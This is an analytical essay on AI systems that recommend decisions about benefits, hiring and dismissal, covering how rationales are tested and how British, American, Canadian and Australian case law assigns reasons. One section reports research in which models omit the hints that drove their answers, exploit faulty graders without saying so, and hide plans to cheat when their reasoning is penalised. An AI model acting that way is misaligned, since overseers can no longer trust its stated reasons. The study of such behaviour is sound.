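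Agencies most often quote the override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, because they can calculate it without recording anything in advance. But advice can influence people to different degrees even when their override rates are similar. The judge in Dane County overrode 24.5% of the recommendations shown, and would have disagreed with about 30% without seeing them. The evaluators who saw GPT-4's rationales overrode about 25%, but would have disagreed with 46% without seeing the recommendations. The advice therefore reduced disagreement almost four times as much, in percentage points, for the evaluators as for the judge.

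Comparing overall outcomes can hide a recommendation's influence if it makes a decision more likely in some cases and less likely in others. Where the system favoured cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 43% otherwise. Where the system favoured release on a signature, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 15% otherwise. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall cash bail rate was 25.6% with the recommendation and 25.2% without it. Detecting influence therefore requires sorting the cases by what the system recommended.

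Time per case can show that an officer approved decisions without reading them, as when forty refusals are approved in eleven seconds. It is much less useful when the officer had enough time to read the case, because an experienced officer may find the deposits in one minute while a new one spends ten minutes reading the system's rationale. In the MIT Solve experiment, decision times did not differ between the three groups, even though their decisions differed a great deal. Mouse clicks were somewhat more informative. When GPT-4 gave a rationale for failing an entry on a checkable criterion, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted evidence.

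All of these measures are the same under endorsement and misled approval. In both cases, the officer spends the same time on the file, consults the same bank statements and accepts the same advice. The two cases differ in whether the system's stated reason is the one that produced its recommendation, and an investigator has to test the system to find out.

### Testing the reasons that models write

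A language model can supply a rationale for any recommendation on request, as ChatGPT did for officials reviewing humanities grants in 2025. A rationale is faithful if it reports what produced the output. Nobody can check this from the rationale alone, so researchers introduce a known cause and see whether the model mentions it.

In the usual test, the researcher asks the model a question and records the answer, then repeats the question with a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful account of its reasoning should include the hint. The score is the share of such switches in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

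In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether language models state their real reasons, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one set-up, they gave the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it. Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by the bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

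Turpin and colleagues also tested social stereotypes, which are closer to the postcode example. They described an ambiguous situation involving two people from different groups, with a weak clue pointing to one of them, then changed the clue to point to the other. A model that relied on the clue would have changed its answer. Sometimes the model blamed the same person both times, citing the clue when it fitted and giving another reason when it did not. An approver who saw only one of the two explanations would have seen a relevant, correctly reported fact that supported the answer.

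These models wrote only a few lines of reasoning before they answered, whereas later models write at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether the longer reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

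In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a faulty grader rewarded wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit this flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Despite these figures, written reasoning can still be informative. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" in a single step, without writing anything about it. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that when a hint took real work to use, models almost always showed the work. In those cases, the written reasoning is part of how the model reaches its answer. This is less reassuring for the benefits case, because a system may have to write out a calculation of income over six months but can react to a postcode in one step, without mentioning it.

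Training can also make written reasoning less candid. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone reading the reasoning. But the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had already reported a similar result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they strongly pressured a model not to write about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. If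 an agency rejected every rationale containing an address and had its supplier retrain the system until none did, the system could likewise keep using postcodes to decide claims without mentioning them in its letters.

A planted hint shows whether a model discloses an influence the researcher already knows about. To discover unknown influences, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) starts from a model's puzzling behaviour, proposes explanations and tests them by editing the prompt. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether it made the mistake. The paper counts a claim about an edit as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. It does not treat the written explanations as the truth, because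 many were compelling but probably partly wrong.

The same method would work on the benefits system. Suppose an auditor takes 200 files that the system recommends refusing, changes only the address, and finds that the recommendation becomes "grant" in 40 of them. If only two of the 40 original rationales mention the address, then the rationales mentioned it in 5% of the cases where it made the difference. The auditor should run each file several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, as Lane and colleagues note about GPT-4. The auditor must also think to test the address, and a system without the postcode might still infer the neighbourhood from the rent or the landlord's name.

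Checking a rationale against the file is easier, but it doesn't show whether the rationale gives the system's real reasons. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, examines whether a model's assessments and reasons are consistent with the applicant's résumé, and states that this does not establish whether they represent the model's internal computation. The check is still useful because it would catch a system that invented a deposit. But the rationale under misled approval would pass, just as it passed the officer's own check.

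In one respect, it is easier to find out why a system made a recommendation than why an officer made a decision. An auditor can give the system the same file as often as necessary, with one fact changed, without earlier tests affecting the result. An officer would remember the file and may also have heard that the applicant is appealing. But the auditor needs the version of the system that made the recommendation and the file as it stood that day. If the supplier has since updated the model and the agency kept only the letter, the auditor can test what the system does now but not why it recommended refusing the applicant.

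## Whose state of mind counts within an organisation

Even if an investigator could find out what the officer was thinking and what caused the system's output, someone would still have to decide which was the agency's reason. An organisation has no mind, so when a legal rule depends on its reason, a court has to choose a person inside it and treat that person's reason as the organisation's. Employment law has the most developed rules for this choice, because the manager who signs a dismissal often knows the employee only through other people's reports. A refusal of housing benefit falls under public law, which has separate rules for officials who adopt someone else's reasoning, but the employment cases deal more directly with misled decision-makers.

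### The mental-process test

Mary Reynolds had worked for the insurer Canada Life since 1968 and was its chief medical officer. In 2010, when she was in her seventies, the company's most senior UK executive, Ian Gilmour, decided to end her contract after colleagues gave him a presentation about problems with her service. She worked from home, did not use email and preferred to dictate her advice over the phone. She claimed age discrimination. The employment tribunal considered only Gilmour's thinking, and found that he was dissatisfied with her service and believed she would not change, for reasons unrelated to her age. On appeal, a judge held that the tribunal should also have examined the motives of the colleagues who had influenced him.

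In *CLFIS (UK) Ltd v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal restored the tribunal's decision. Lord Justice Underhill applied the mental-process test, under which a dismissal is normally discriminatory only if age or another protected characteristic influenced the person who decided on it, consciously or not. If several people decide together, a discriminatory motive in any one of them is enough. But someone who only supplies information or opinions for another person's decision does not take part in it. Underhill accepted that it can be hard to tell whether someoneớ helped make a decision or only contributed information or opinions to it.

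He used the term "tainted information" for cases where an honest manager relies on a report from a colleague with a discriminatory motive. Both sides agreed that the employee should have a remedy against the employer but disagreed about how the law provides one. On the composite approach, a court joins the manager's act to the colleague's motive, which makes the dismissal itself discriminatory. On the separate acts approach, the colleague's report is the act of discrimination, and the employee can claim for the loss of her job as damage that the report caused.

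Underhill rejected the composite approach mainly because it would be unfair to the manager.

1. An honest manager dismisses someone on the strength of a colleague's ageist report.
2. If a court joins the colleague's motive to the manager's act, the dismissal is discriminatory and the employer is liable for it.
3. But the legislation makes the employee who commits a discriminatory act personally liable too, so the manager would have to pay for a motive he never had.

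The separate acts approach places that personal liability on the colleague who wrote the report.

Reynolds's barrister objected that an employee usually knows only who dismissed her. The bad information might have started several stages earlier, and the time limit for a claim might pass before she found out. Underhill took this seriously, but replied that the employer's defence should normally show whose report the manager relied on, that tribunals can extend the time limit, and that the employee has to prove the colleague's motive on either approach. This reply works less well if the report came from an AI system, because the employer's defence may then name only the software.

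The court did not strictly need to choose between the approaches, since Reynolds had never alleged that the colleagues in Bristol were biased. Later judges have followed its choice anyway. *The importance of Reynolds in discrimination cases* (Brown, 2023) describes an appeal in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned a finding of pregnancy discrimination because the original tribunal had not considered *Reynolds*.

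The mental-process test fails to identify what went wrong when an officer is misled into approving a decision, because a court that examined only the officer's thinking would find no fault with it. The philosophical accounts of basing have the same limitation.

However, the court does not need to examine anyone's thinking if the act is discriminatory in itself, as an age limit is. If a system recommended against everyone over 70, an employee could argue that the manager who applied its rule had discriminated, whatever he was thinking. That argument is an inference from *Reynolds*, and it would not cover a rule about postcodes, because a postcode is not a protected characteristic. Applying a postcode rule to everyone could still be indirect discrimination, whatever the motive, if it puts one protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it.

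### A reason hidden from the decision-maker

Royal Mail hired Ms Jhuti as a media specialist in September 2013, with a six-month trial period. Within weeks, she suspected that colleagues were offering customers incentives that broke the guidance of the regulator, Ofcom. The extra sales would have helped one colleague, and indirectly Jhuti's line manager, Mr Widmer, to earn a bonus. She reported her suspicions to Widmer in three emails. He met her for four hours, asked whether she was sure she wanted to make the allegations, and pointed out that she was still in her trial period. She apologised and, at his suggestion, sent an email withdrawing the allegations.

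Widmer then built up a record of poor performance against Jhuti. He gave her new targets, set up weekly meetings that nobody else on his team had to attend, and told human resources that he would compile examples of her failings. The employment tribunal later found that he had no genuine serious concerns about her work and was setting her up to fail. When he was away sick, the team leader who stood in for him said she was happy with Jhuti's progress. By March 2014, Jhuti was too ill with stress to work, and she never went back.

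Royal Mail appointed another manager, Ms Vickers, to decide whether to dismiss Jhuti. Vickers had never dealt with her, and her instructions seem to have been to review the evidence rather than investigate. Her papers included the email in which Jhuti withdrew the allegations, but not the emails in which she had made them. Jhuti was too ill to attend a meeting and sent about 50 long emails instead, many of them incoherent. In one exchange she wrote of being "sacked for telling the truth". Vickers asked Widmer what this meant, and he replied that Jhuti had accepted she had misunderstood. Vickers dismissed Jhuti for poor performance, and sincerely believed that this was the reason.

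Under British law, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it is that the employee blew the whistle. Three courts ruled on one such case before it reached the Supreme Court.

- The employment tribunal held that the reason was poor performance, because the whistleblowing had played no part in Vickers's reasoning. It added that Widmer's conduct had made the dismissal inevitable.
- In 2016, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that if a manager responsible for the employee had manipulated the decision, his reason could count as the employer's.
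- In 2017, the Court of Appeal held that only the thinking of the person authorised to dismiss her counted. Underhill, who gave the judgment, considered himself bound by an earlier decision, *Orr v Milton Keynes Council*.

In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the appeal tribunal. Lord Wilson relied on a principle from *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a Privy Council case about a New Zealand statute that required companies to report certain investments as soon as they knew they held them. A company's chief investment officer had improperly bought such an investment on its behalf, and only one colleague knew. Lord Hoffmann said that a court should ask whose knowledge the particular rule was meant to count as the company's, given its wording and purpose. The Privy Council held that the investment officer's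 knowledge counted, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty to report if its investment staff told nobody else. It did not decide whether he directed the company in any more general sense.

On this principle, an organisation can have one person's state of mind for one rule and someone else's for another. Parliament had meant to protect employees whose whistleblowing was the real reason for their dismissal, and Wilson saw no reason why a manager's invention should defeat that protection. But he kept the exception narrow. Courts generally need look no further than the reasons of the appointed decision-maker, unless

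1. someone in the hierarchy of responsibility above the employee decides that she should be dismissed for a particular reason,
2. that person hides the reason behind an invented one, and
3. the decision-maker adopts the invented reason.

The hidden reason is then the reason for the dismissal. Wilson called the facts extreme and did not expect many cases like them.

Under this ruling, Vickers's own reason for the dismissal was still poor performance. The court attributed Widmer's state of mind to Royal Mail, not to Vickers, and Jhuti's barrister had accepted that it would be artificial to treat the decision-maker as knowing what the manager knew. An employer can therefore dismiss someone for a reason that the person who signed the letter did not have.

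This looks much like the composite approach that Underhill had rejected, since it combines Vickers's act with Widmer's motive. But only an employer can be liable for unfair dismissal, so Vickers could not be liable and the argument about fairness to the manager did not apply.

Wilson did not overrule *Orr*, but he qualified it narrowly. In *Orr*, a manager had made a racially discriminatory remark to a youth worker, who lost his temper. The manager told the officer in charge about the outburst but not about the remark. His account was true but incomplete, whereas Widmer had invented a false one. The difference between omitting facts and inventing them becomes important when the reason comes from software.

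### When influence is not enough

Ann Henderson, an embryologist, made several disclosures about staffing at her clinic between 2019 and 2021. Her line manager tried to negotiate her departure and, when she declined, began disciplinary proceedings. He had planned to conduct the hearing himself, but when the date changed, a more senior manager from another company in the group took over. The senior manager had joined only that month and knew nothing of the disclosures. She relied heavily on material from the line manager and a colleague in human resources, spoke to the line manager during an adjournment, and dismissed Henderson for misconduct.

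The tribunal found that hostility to the disclosures had "filtered through" into the decision. It held that the disclosures were not the main reason for the dismissal, so the claim for automatically unfair dismissal failed. But it held the dismissing manager personally liable under a separate provision that protects whistleblowers from ill-treatment by their colleagues.

In *Henderson v GCRM Ltd & Ors* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned both conclusions. Lord Fairley held that a court can attribute a hidden reason to the employer only if a manager has dishonestly given the decision-maker a false or distorted picture. If Henderson's line manager honestly believed she had committed misconduct, his influence would not be enough, even if he had started the proceedings because of her disclosures. The employment tribunal had not clearly found whether he had manipulated the evidence,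 so Fairley sent that question back.

He dismissed the claim against the manager who had signed. He held, as Underhill had argued in *Reynolds*, that Parliament could not have intended to impose unlimited liability on an innocent person for someone else's motive. Henderson could have sued her line manager for his own conduct before the dismissal, but she had complained only about the dismissal.

For Fairley, the decisive question in this case was whether the line manager had lied. None of the measures of causal contribution would have settled the case, although the manager started the process, shaped the evidence and briefed the decision-maker, and there might have been no hearing without him.

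### Intent and proximate cause in the United States

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and a member of the US Army Reserve, which took him away for one weekend a month and two to three weeks a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented this and asked a colleague to help her get rid of him. Her superior, Michael Korenchuk, was also hostile. Mulally gave Staub a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that Staub said did not exist. Three months later, Korenchuk reported that Staub had disobeyed the warning. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, read Staub's personnel file and fired him. When Staub complained that Mulally had invented the original charge, Buck stood by her decision without asking Mulally about it.

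Nobody suggested that Buck herself was hostile to the Reserve. American lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling hot chestnuts from a fire. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeal court reversed the verdict because Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her.

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court reversed the appeal court. Like Underhill, Justice Scalia was unwilling simply to add one person's motive to another person's act. If the person who fires an employee has no idea that bias lies behind a report, he thought it "a considerable stretch" to call the bias a motivating factor. Instead, he traced both the motive and the responsibility to the supervisor. The employer is liable if a supervisor

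- does something out of hostility to the employee's military service,
- intends it to lead to a dismissal or another penalty at work, and
- thereby becomes a proximate cause of that penalty, meaning that the link is not too remote or indirect.

The decision-maker's use of her own judgement does not automatically break the link between the supervisor's biased act and the dismissal, so Buck's decision did not protect the hospital, although Hart and Honoré's principle about later interventions might suggest that it would. The hospital also argued that an independent investigation should clear the employer, but Scalia refused to make this a fixed rule. The employer is not liable if it proves that the investigation led to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. But the biased report can still be a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that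 the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it. An investigator who relies on facts from the biased supervisor has in effect handed part of the investigation to him.

This could excuse more than the but-for test would. Suppose the recommender in the misled approval case were a clerk who disliked people from the man's side of the river. Without the clerk's prejudice, the man would have received his benefit. But the officer checked the bank statements herself, and a claimant over the limit is entitled to nothing. The agency could probably show, by analogy with *Staub*, that the refusal was justified apart from the clerk's recommendation, even though the man's neighbour fared better.

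Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but would have looked to the motive of whoever made the decision. He wrote that an officer who merely rubber-stamps a recommendation has really delegated the decision to the recommender. The same applies to an officer who is warned of possible bias and does not look into it, but not to one who investigates reasonably and finds nothing. This is a persuasive account of unread approval when the recommender is a person, whose motive then becomes the employer's. But if the recommender is an AI system, the decision has been delegated to something that may have no motives. Only two justices supported the account, and the majority rejected Alito's view that a reasonable investigation should clear the employer.

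The American rule is easier to satisfy than *Jhuti* in one respect, because the supervisor does not have to hide or invent a reason. A similar rule would probably have made it easier for Henderson to win, since her line manager wanted her to leave and the tribunal had found that her disclosures motivated him. But the American rule is harder to satisfy than Underhill's separate acts approach. A biased report is unlawful in itself under the British age regulations, whether or not its author wanted anyone to lose a job, but the American military-service statute also requires the employee to show that the supervisor intended the penalty.

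### Applying these rules to AI

Suppose the benefits agency also uses an AI system to rate its own staff. Ruth, an officer at the agency, has told the auditors that colleagues are refusing claims without reading them. The system ranks her last in her office and recommends dismissing her. The approver, a personnel manager, accepts the recommendation in good faith. For the American rule, suppose instead that Ruth is a reservist and that her military service takes the place of the whistleblowing.

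None of the judgments discussed so far involved software. The last column of the table is therefore inference.

| What lay behind the recommendation | What courts have held about human managers | How the rules would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| A biased score that nobody knew about | Influence without dishonesty is not enough (*Henderson*), nor is a foreseeable dismissal that nobody intended (*Staub*) | Neither the British nor the American rule covers it |
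| A misleading rationale written by software | A senior manager's hidden reason replaces the one he invented (*Jhuti*), but a true and incomplete account does not have this effect (*Orr*) | Neither rule covers it, unless perhaps a manager knew |
| A manager using the system to hide his motive | The manager's hidden reason counts (*Jhuti*), and so does his intent if he helped to cause the dismissal (*Staub*) | Both rules cover it |

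The biased score might arise because the system learned from old staff ratings in which managers had marked down people who complained. It marks Ruth down too, and nobody at the agency realises. No one has decided to dismiss her for whistleblowing, and no one is hiding anything. Her lawyer might point to the managers who wrote the old ratings, some of whom may well have wanted to punish people who complained. But any who did meant to harm their own staff, not an officer they had never met, and the link to Ruth's dismissal years later is weak. In *Jhuti*, Wilson described the problem as deciding which human being's state of mind should count as the company's, but here no human being has the relevant state of mind.

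Ruth could still argue that it was unreasonable to dismiss her on the basis of a score. Henderson won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim because the tribunal found that the dismissing manager's belief was sincere but did not rest on reasonable grounds or a reasonable inquiry. But an ordinary claim requires a minimum period of employment, which Jhuti did not have. Winning one would also show only that the agency had been careless, not that Ruth lost her job because she went to the auditors.

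In the second version, another program writes that Ruth closes too few cases. The personnel manager confirms this from the figures, but it had no effect on the system's recommendation. As at Royal Mail, an honest decision-maker adopts a stated reason that differs from the real one. The best argument for treating the two cases alike comes from *Meridian*. If the rule is meant to protect whistleblowers, it seems odd that an employer should escape it because a program concealed the real reason, particularly when the employer chose the program.

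The arguments against are stronger as the law stands. Wilson's conditions require a person who chooses a reason and hides it, and he agreed that courts should not stretch the word "reason". Fairley requires dishonesty, and a program that searches a file for something plausible is not obviously trying to deceive anyone. The stated reason is also true, which brings the case closer to *Orr*. A court that found for Ruth would therefore be extending the rule in *Jhuti*.

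The case would be harder if a director had learned from the supplier's tests that the system marked down people who complained, and had kept using it to save money. She would know that some of the rationales were misleading. But she would not have decided that Ruth should be dismissed for whistleblowing, so Wilson's first condition would still be in doubt. In the United States, the director's knowledge might be enough for intent, because Scalia noted that intent in traditional tort law includes believing that a result is substantially certain. Ruth would also have to prove that the director kept the system out of hostility, but the director's reason was to save money.

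In the third version, Ruth's line manager wants to get rid of her because she went to the auditors. He uploads every complaint about her and none of the praise, asks the system to assess her weaknesses, and forwards the result as if it were a routine rating. This is close to the decided cases, because the system's assessment plays the same role as Widmer's emails, and Wilson's conditions do not require the manager to write the false reason himself. Under the American rule, the line manager has acted with a forbidden motive, intended the dismissal and helped to cause it. The personnel manager's review would not clear the agency if she relied on the documents he had selected. Ruth might have better evidence than Jhuti did if the system keeps a record of what the line manager uploaded and asked.

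The rules may not protect her if the person hiding a motive is not her superior. Wilson limited his exception to people above the employee in the hierarchy, and Scalia left open what happens when a co-worker is responsible. A developer at the software supplier is even further removed from the employer's hierarchy. Underhill gave the example of an employer that dismisses someone because of a secretly discriminatory report by an outside regulator, and said that nobody would attribute the regulator's motive to the employer. If he is right, it would seem that the motive of a supplier that deliberately built a prejudice into its product could not be attributed to the employer either.

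### Suing the supplier as the employer's agent

An American judge has considered nearly that situation. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and has a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that use screening software from Workday, and every one of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday instead of the employers. At a hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked Workday's lawyers about a supplier that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. The lawyers accepted that a claim against an employer for intentional discrimination would fail unless the employer knew what the tool was doing. Lin concluded that it appeared nobody would be liable unless the supplier could be.

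In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided that a software supplier can be liable as the employer's agent. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of the employer. In her view, this covers an outside company to which employers have delegated one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. The plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did more than mechanically apply employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. It made no difference that software, rather than a person, did this. Otherwise, Lin reasoned, a company that unlawfully calculated lower pensions for women could escape liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation.

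This theory makes the supplier answerable for its own part in the decision and does not attribute a state of mind to the employer or the software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, to proceed. He can win those without showing that anyone had a bad motive. The theory therefore works best for a score whose bias nobody knew about, where *Jhuti* and *Staub* are least useful.

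In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that the central question is whether the system puts applicants over 40 at a disadvantage, and that common evidence can answer it regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to show at this stage which of the employers' staff endorsed recommendations, which deferred to them and which never read the applications. Workday can still argue later that the applicants' situations differ too much for a joint claim.

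In early 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. She dismissed some of the state-law claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them. On 22 June, she allowed the amended California claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable too.

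The June ruling also let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as gaps for medical leave. But Lin struck out a new argument based on Workday's use of the same procedures to hire its own staff, because she had not given permission to add it. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused Workday permission on 6 July to appeal immediately on the age claims. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reports that the parties were litigating over discovery by August. All of these rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and none found that Workday's tools discriminate.

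The agency theory also has a weak point, because a common-law agent acts under the principal's control and employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its results. Chang argues that a right of control is enough even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, override individual rejections or end the contract. But one reason Lin gave for not applying an earlier case, which protected individual supervisors from liability, was that Workday did not appear to be under its customers' tight control. Workday could reply that if its customers have so little control, it is not their agent. Chang's argument is plausible for an employer that reviews rejections and could reverse them, but less so for one that never learns whom the software has rejected.

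Chang also expects Workday to argue that the theory has lost its support because the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. He replies that the theory rests on the statute's word "agent", which courts read in its ordinary common-law sense, not on the Commission's opinion. This seems right on the wording, though no appeal court has yet ruled on it in Mobley's case.

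British claimants could try something similar. The regulations in *Reynolds* made an employer liable for what an agent did with the employer's authority, but the case did not test whether a software supplier could be an agent. Even if a court decided that it could, that would settle only who must pay. A rejected applicant could win a claim about the system's overall results without finding out why it had rejected her.

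## When officials and judges adopt reasoning they did not produce

In employment cases, courts look for the person whose motive should count. Courts that review officials usually start from a document and ask whether they can treat its reasoning as the official's own. Ministers, councillors and judges have long signed what their staff drafted, so there is plenty of law on this, but almost all of it assumes that a person did the drafting.

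### Reasons taken from the file

Mavis Baker came to Canada from Jamaica as a visitor in 1981, stayed on illegally and supported herself for 11 years as a live-in domestic worker. She had four children in Canada. In 1993, facing deportation, she asked on humanitarian grounds for permission to apply for permanent residence without leaving the country. An immigration officer, Caden, refused in a letter that gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent the notes of a junior officer, Lorenz, who had summarised the file for Caden and made a recommendation. Lorenz had written that Baker would be "a tremendous strain on our social welfare systems" and that Canada could no longer afford such generosity.

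In *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada took the notes of a subordinate, Lorenz, "by inference" to be the reasons for the decision, because the department had supplied them when asked for reasons and had no other record. Until then, some lower courts had refused to treat a subordinate's notes as the decision-maker's reasons.

The inference helped Baker. The government argued that any bias in the notes was irrelevant because Caden had made the decision and was only reviewing a recommendation. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the duty to be impartial applies to every immigration officer who plays a significant role, and that if the notes were the reasons, their apparent bias tainted the decision. The Court did not need to decide whether Caden shared Lorenz's opinions. In *Jhuti*, by contrast, a subordinate's motive counted only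 because he had hidden it behind an invented reason.

Caden may have weighed the notes carefully, or he may just have trusted Lorenz. Under *Baker*, the notes count as the reasons for the decision either way. If the system's output were the only record in the benefits office, it would probably count as the reasons in the same way, whether the official endorsed it, deferred to it or approved it unread. Under misled approval, the deposits would also be taken as the reason, because the postcode appears nowhere in the file. The claimant gets reasons to challenge, but no assurance that anyone acted on them.

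English courts draw a similar inference about planning committees. A council's planning officer writes a report recommending whether to approve a proposed building, and elected councillors then vote. If they follow the recommendation, a court will normally infer that they adopted the report's reasoning, as the Court of Appeal explained in *R (Palmer) v Herefordshire Council* (2016). This inference can be wrong, but it is sensible because councillors receive the report before a public meeting and then discuss it.

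Councillors cannot be inferred to have adopted an officer's reasoning if there is evidence that they acted on something else. The minutes might show that they rejected the officer's analysis but liked the building anyway, or new information might have come in after the officer finished the report. Nor can the inference be drawn if they vote against the officer's recommendation. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), councillors approved a large housing scheme in protected countryside although their officers had advised them to reduce it. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to give reasons of their own, and quashed the permission because they had not done so adequately.

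When councillors adopt the reasoning of a misleading report, its mistakes become theirs. In *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling Borough Council* (2017), the Court of Appeal said that judges should read reports to councillors generously, but should intervene if a report seriously misled them on a point that mattered and nobody corrected it before the vote. This helps a claimant more than the mental-process test would, because nobody has to show that the report's author had a bad motive. But the court has to be able to see the error, and a report that cites real deposits but leaves out the postcode would look accurate.

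### How much the official must do personally

In the 1930s, the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, relying instead on conversations with his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if they could prove this. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", by which he meant that the person must consider the evidence. An examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift and analyse it first.

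The agents' lawyers eventually questioned the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. When the litigation returned to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Courts do not question judges about how they reached a verdict, and Frankfurter thought officials deserved the same respect.

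Under the two rulings, an official has to consider the case, but the people affected can't normally ask whether she did. American courts allow such questions only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. They can also compare an agency's stated reason with its files, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government had said that it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The majority concluded from the documents that this reason was contrived, and sent the decision back. A claimant whose refusal an officer approved in a batch of forty has no comparable documents, but the software's log may show that the officer never opened his file, and nobody has to question her to obtain it.

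Australian law requires less of ministers. Joseph McQueen, an American citizen, lost his Australian visa in 2019 because he failed the statutory character test. He asked the immigration minister to restore it, and sent handwritten pleas, letters from his partner and children, and other documents. The minister chose to decide the case personally. His department gave him a 13-page summary, a 15-page draft of reasons for refusing, and the 213 pages of original documents. He read the summary and the draft, then signed. The proof of his decision was a photograph of the signed page in a ring binder, open on someone's lap in a car.

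The Federal Court held that the minister had to read the originals himself, partly because a plea in a man's own handwriting may be more persuasive than a summary. The High Court of Australia reversed this in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). It held that a minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate and gives a full account of the essential content. He may also adopt draft reasons if they "actually represent why" he reached his decision.

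The minister signed reasons stating that he had considered the documents McQueen submitted, but the High Court of Australia accepted that he had not. The untrue statement did not invalidate his decision, because the appeal was only about whether he had to read the documents. An AI system that puts the same stock sentence into every draft letter would make the letter untrue each time an officer signed it without opening the file.

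Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, describes how some ministers seem to know every important detail while others appear simply to "tick and flick". Accurate drafts can make it hard to tell afterwards which kind of minister made the decision. The proviso about why the minister decided is stricter than *Baker*, but someone has to be able to prove that the minister did not meet it.

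The law also attributes the department's knowledge and mistakes to the minister. If a summary omits an important fact that he was bound to consider, he has failed to consider it, however carefully he read the summary. Later cases add that a summary may be unsuitable if an argument loses its force when shortened, and that a minister whose summary refers him to a document must at least consider whether to read it.

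These rules about omissions transfer well to AI because they depend on what is missing, not on the author's state of mind. If a generated summary left out the letter showing that the £600 was a loan repayment, the officer who relied on it would not have taken the letter into account. Claimants' lawyers should therefore look for relevant evidence that the summary left out. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) identifies a risk that inaccurate information will enter asylum decisions, and finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions.

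It is less clear that the system's knowledge should count as the official's at all. A minister gets the benefit of the department's knowledge because its staff serve under him and he answers for them. Under a related British rule, the *Carltona* principle, an official in a minister's department can exercise the minister's powers as the minister. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, argues for using that principle to challenge public decisions made by machine learning without an accountable, identifiable human. A supplier's software is not a civil servant, and if no official has checked its work, there may be nobody for the principle to apply to.

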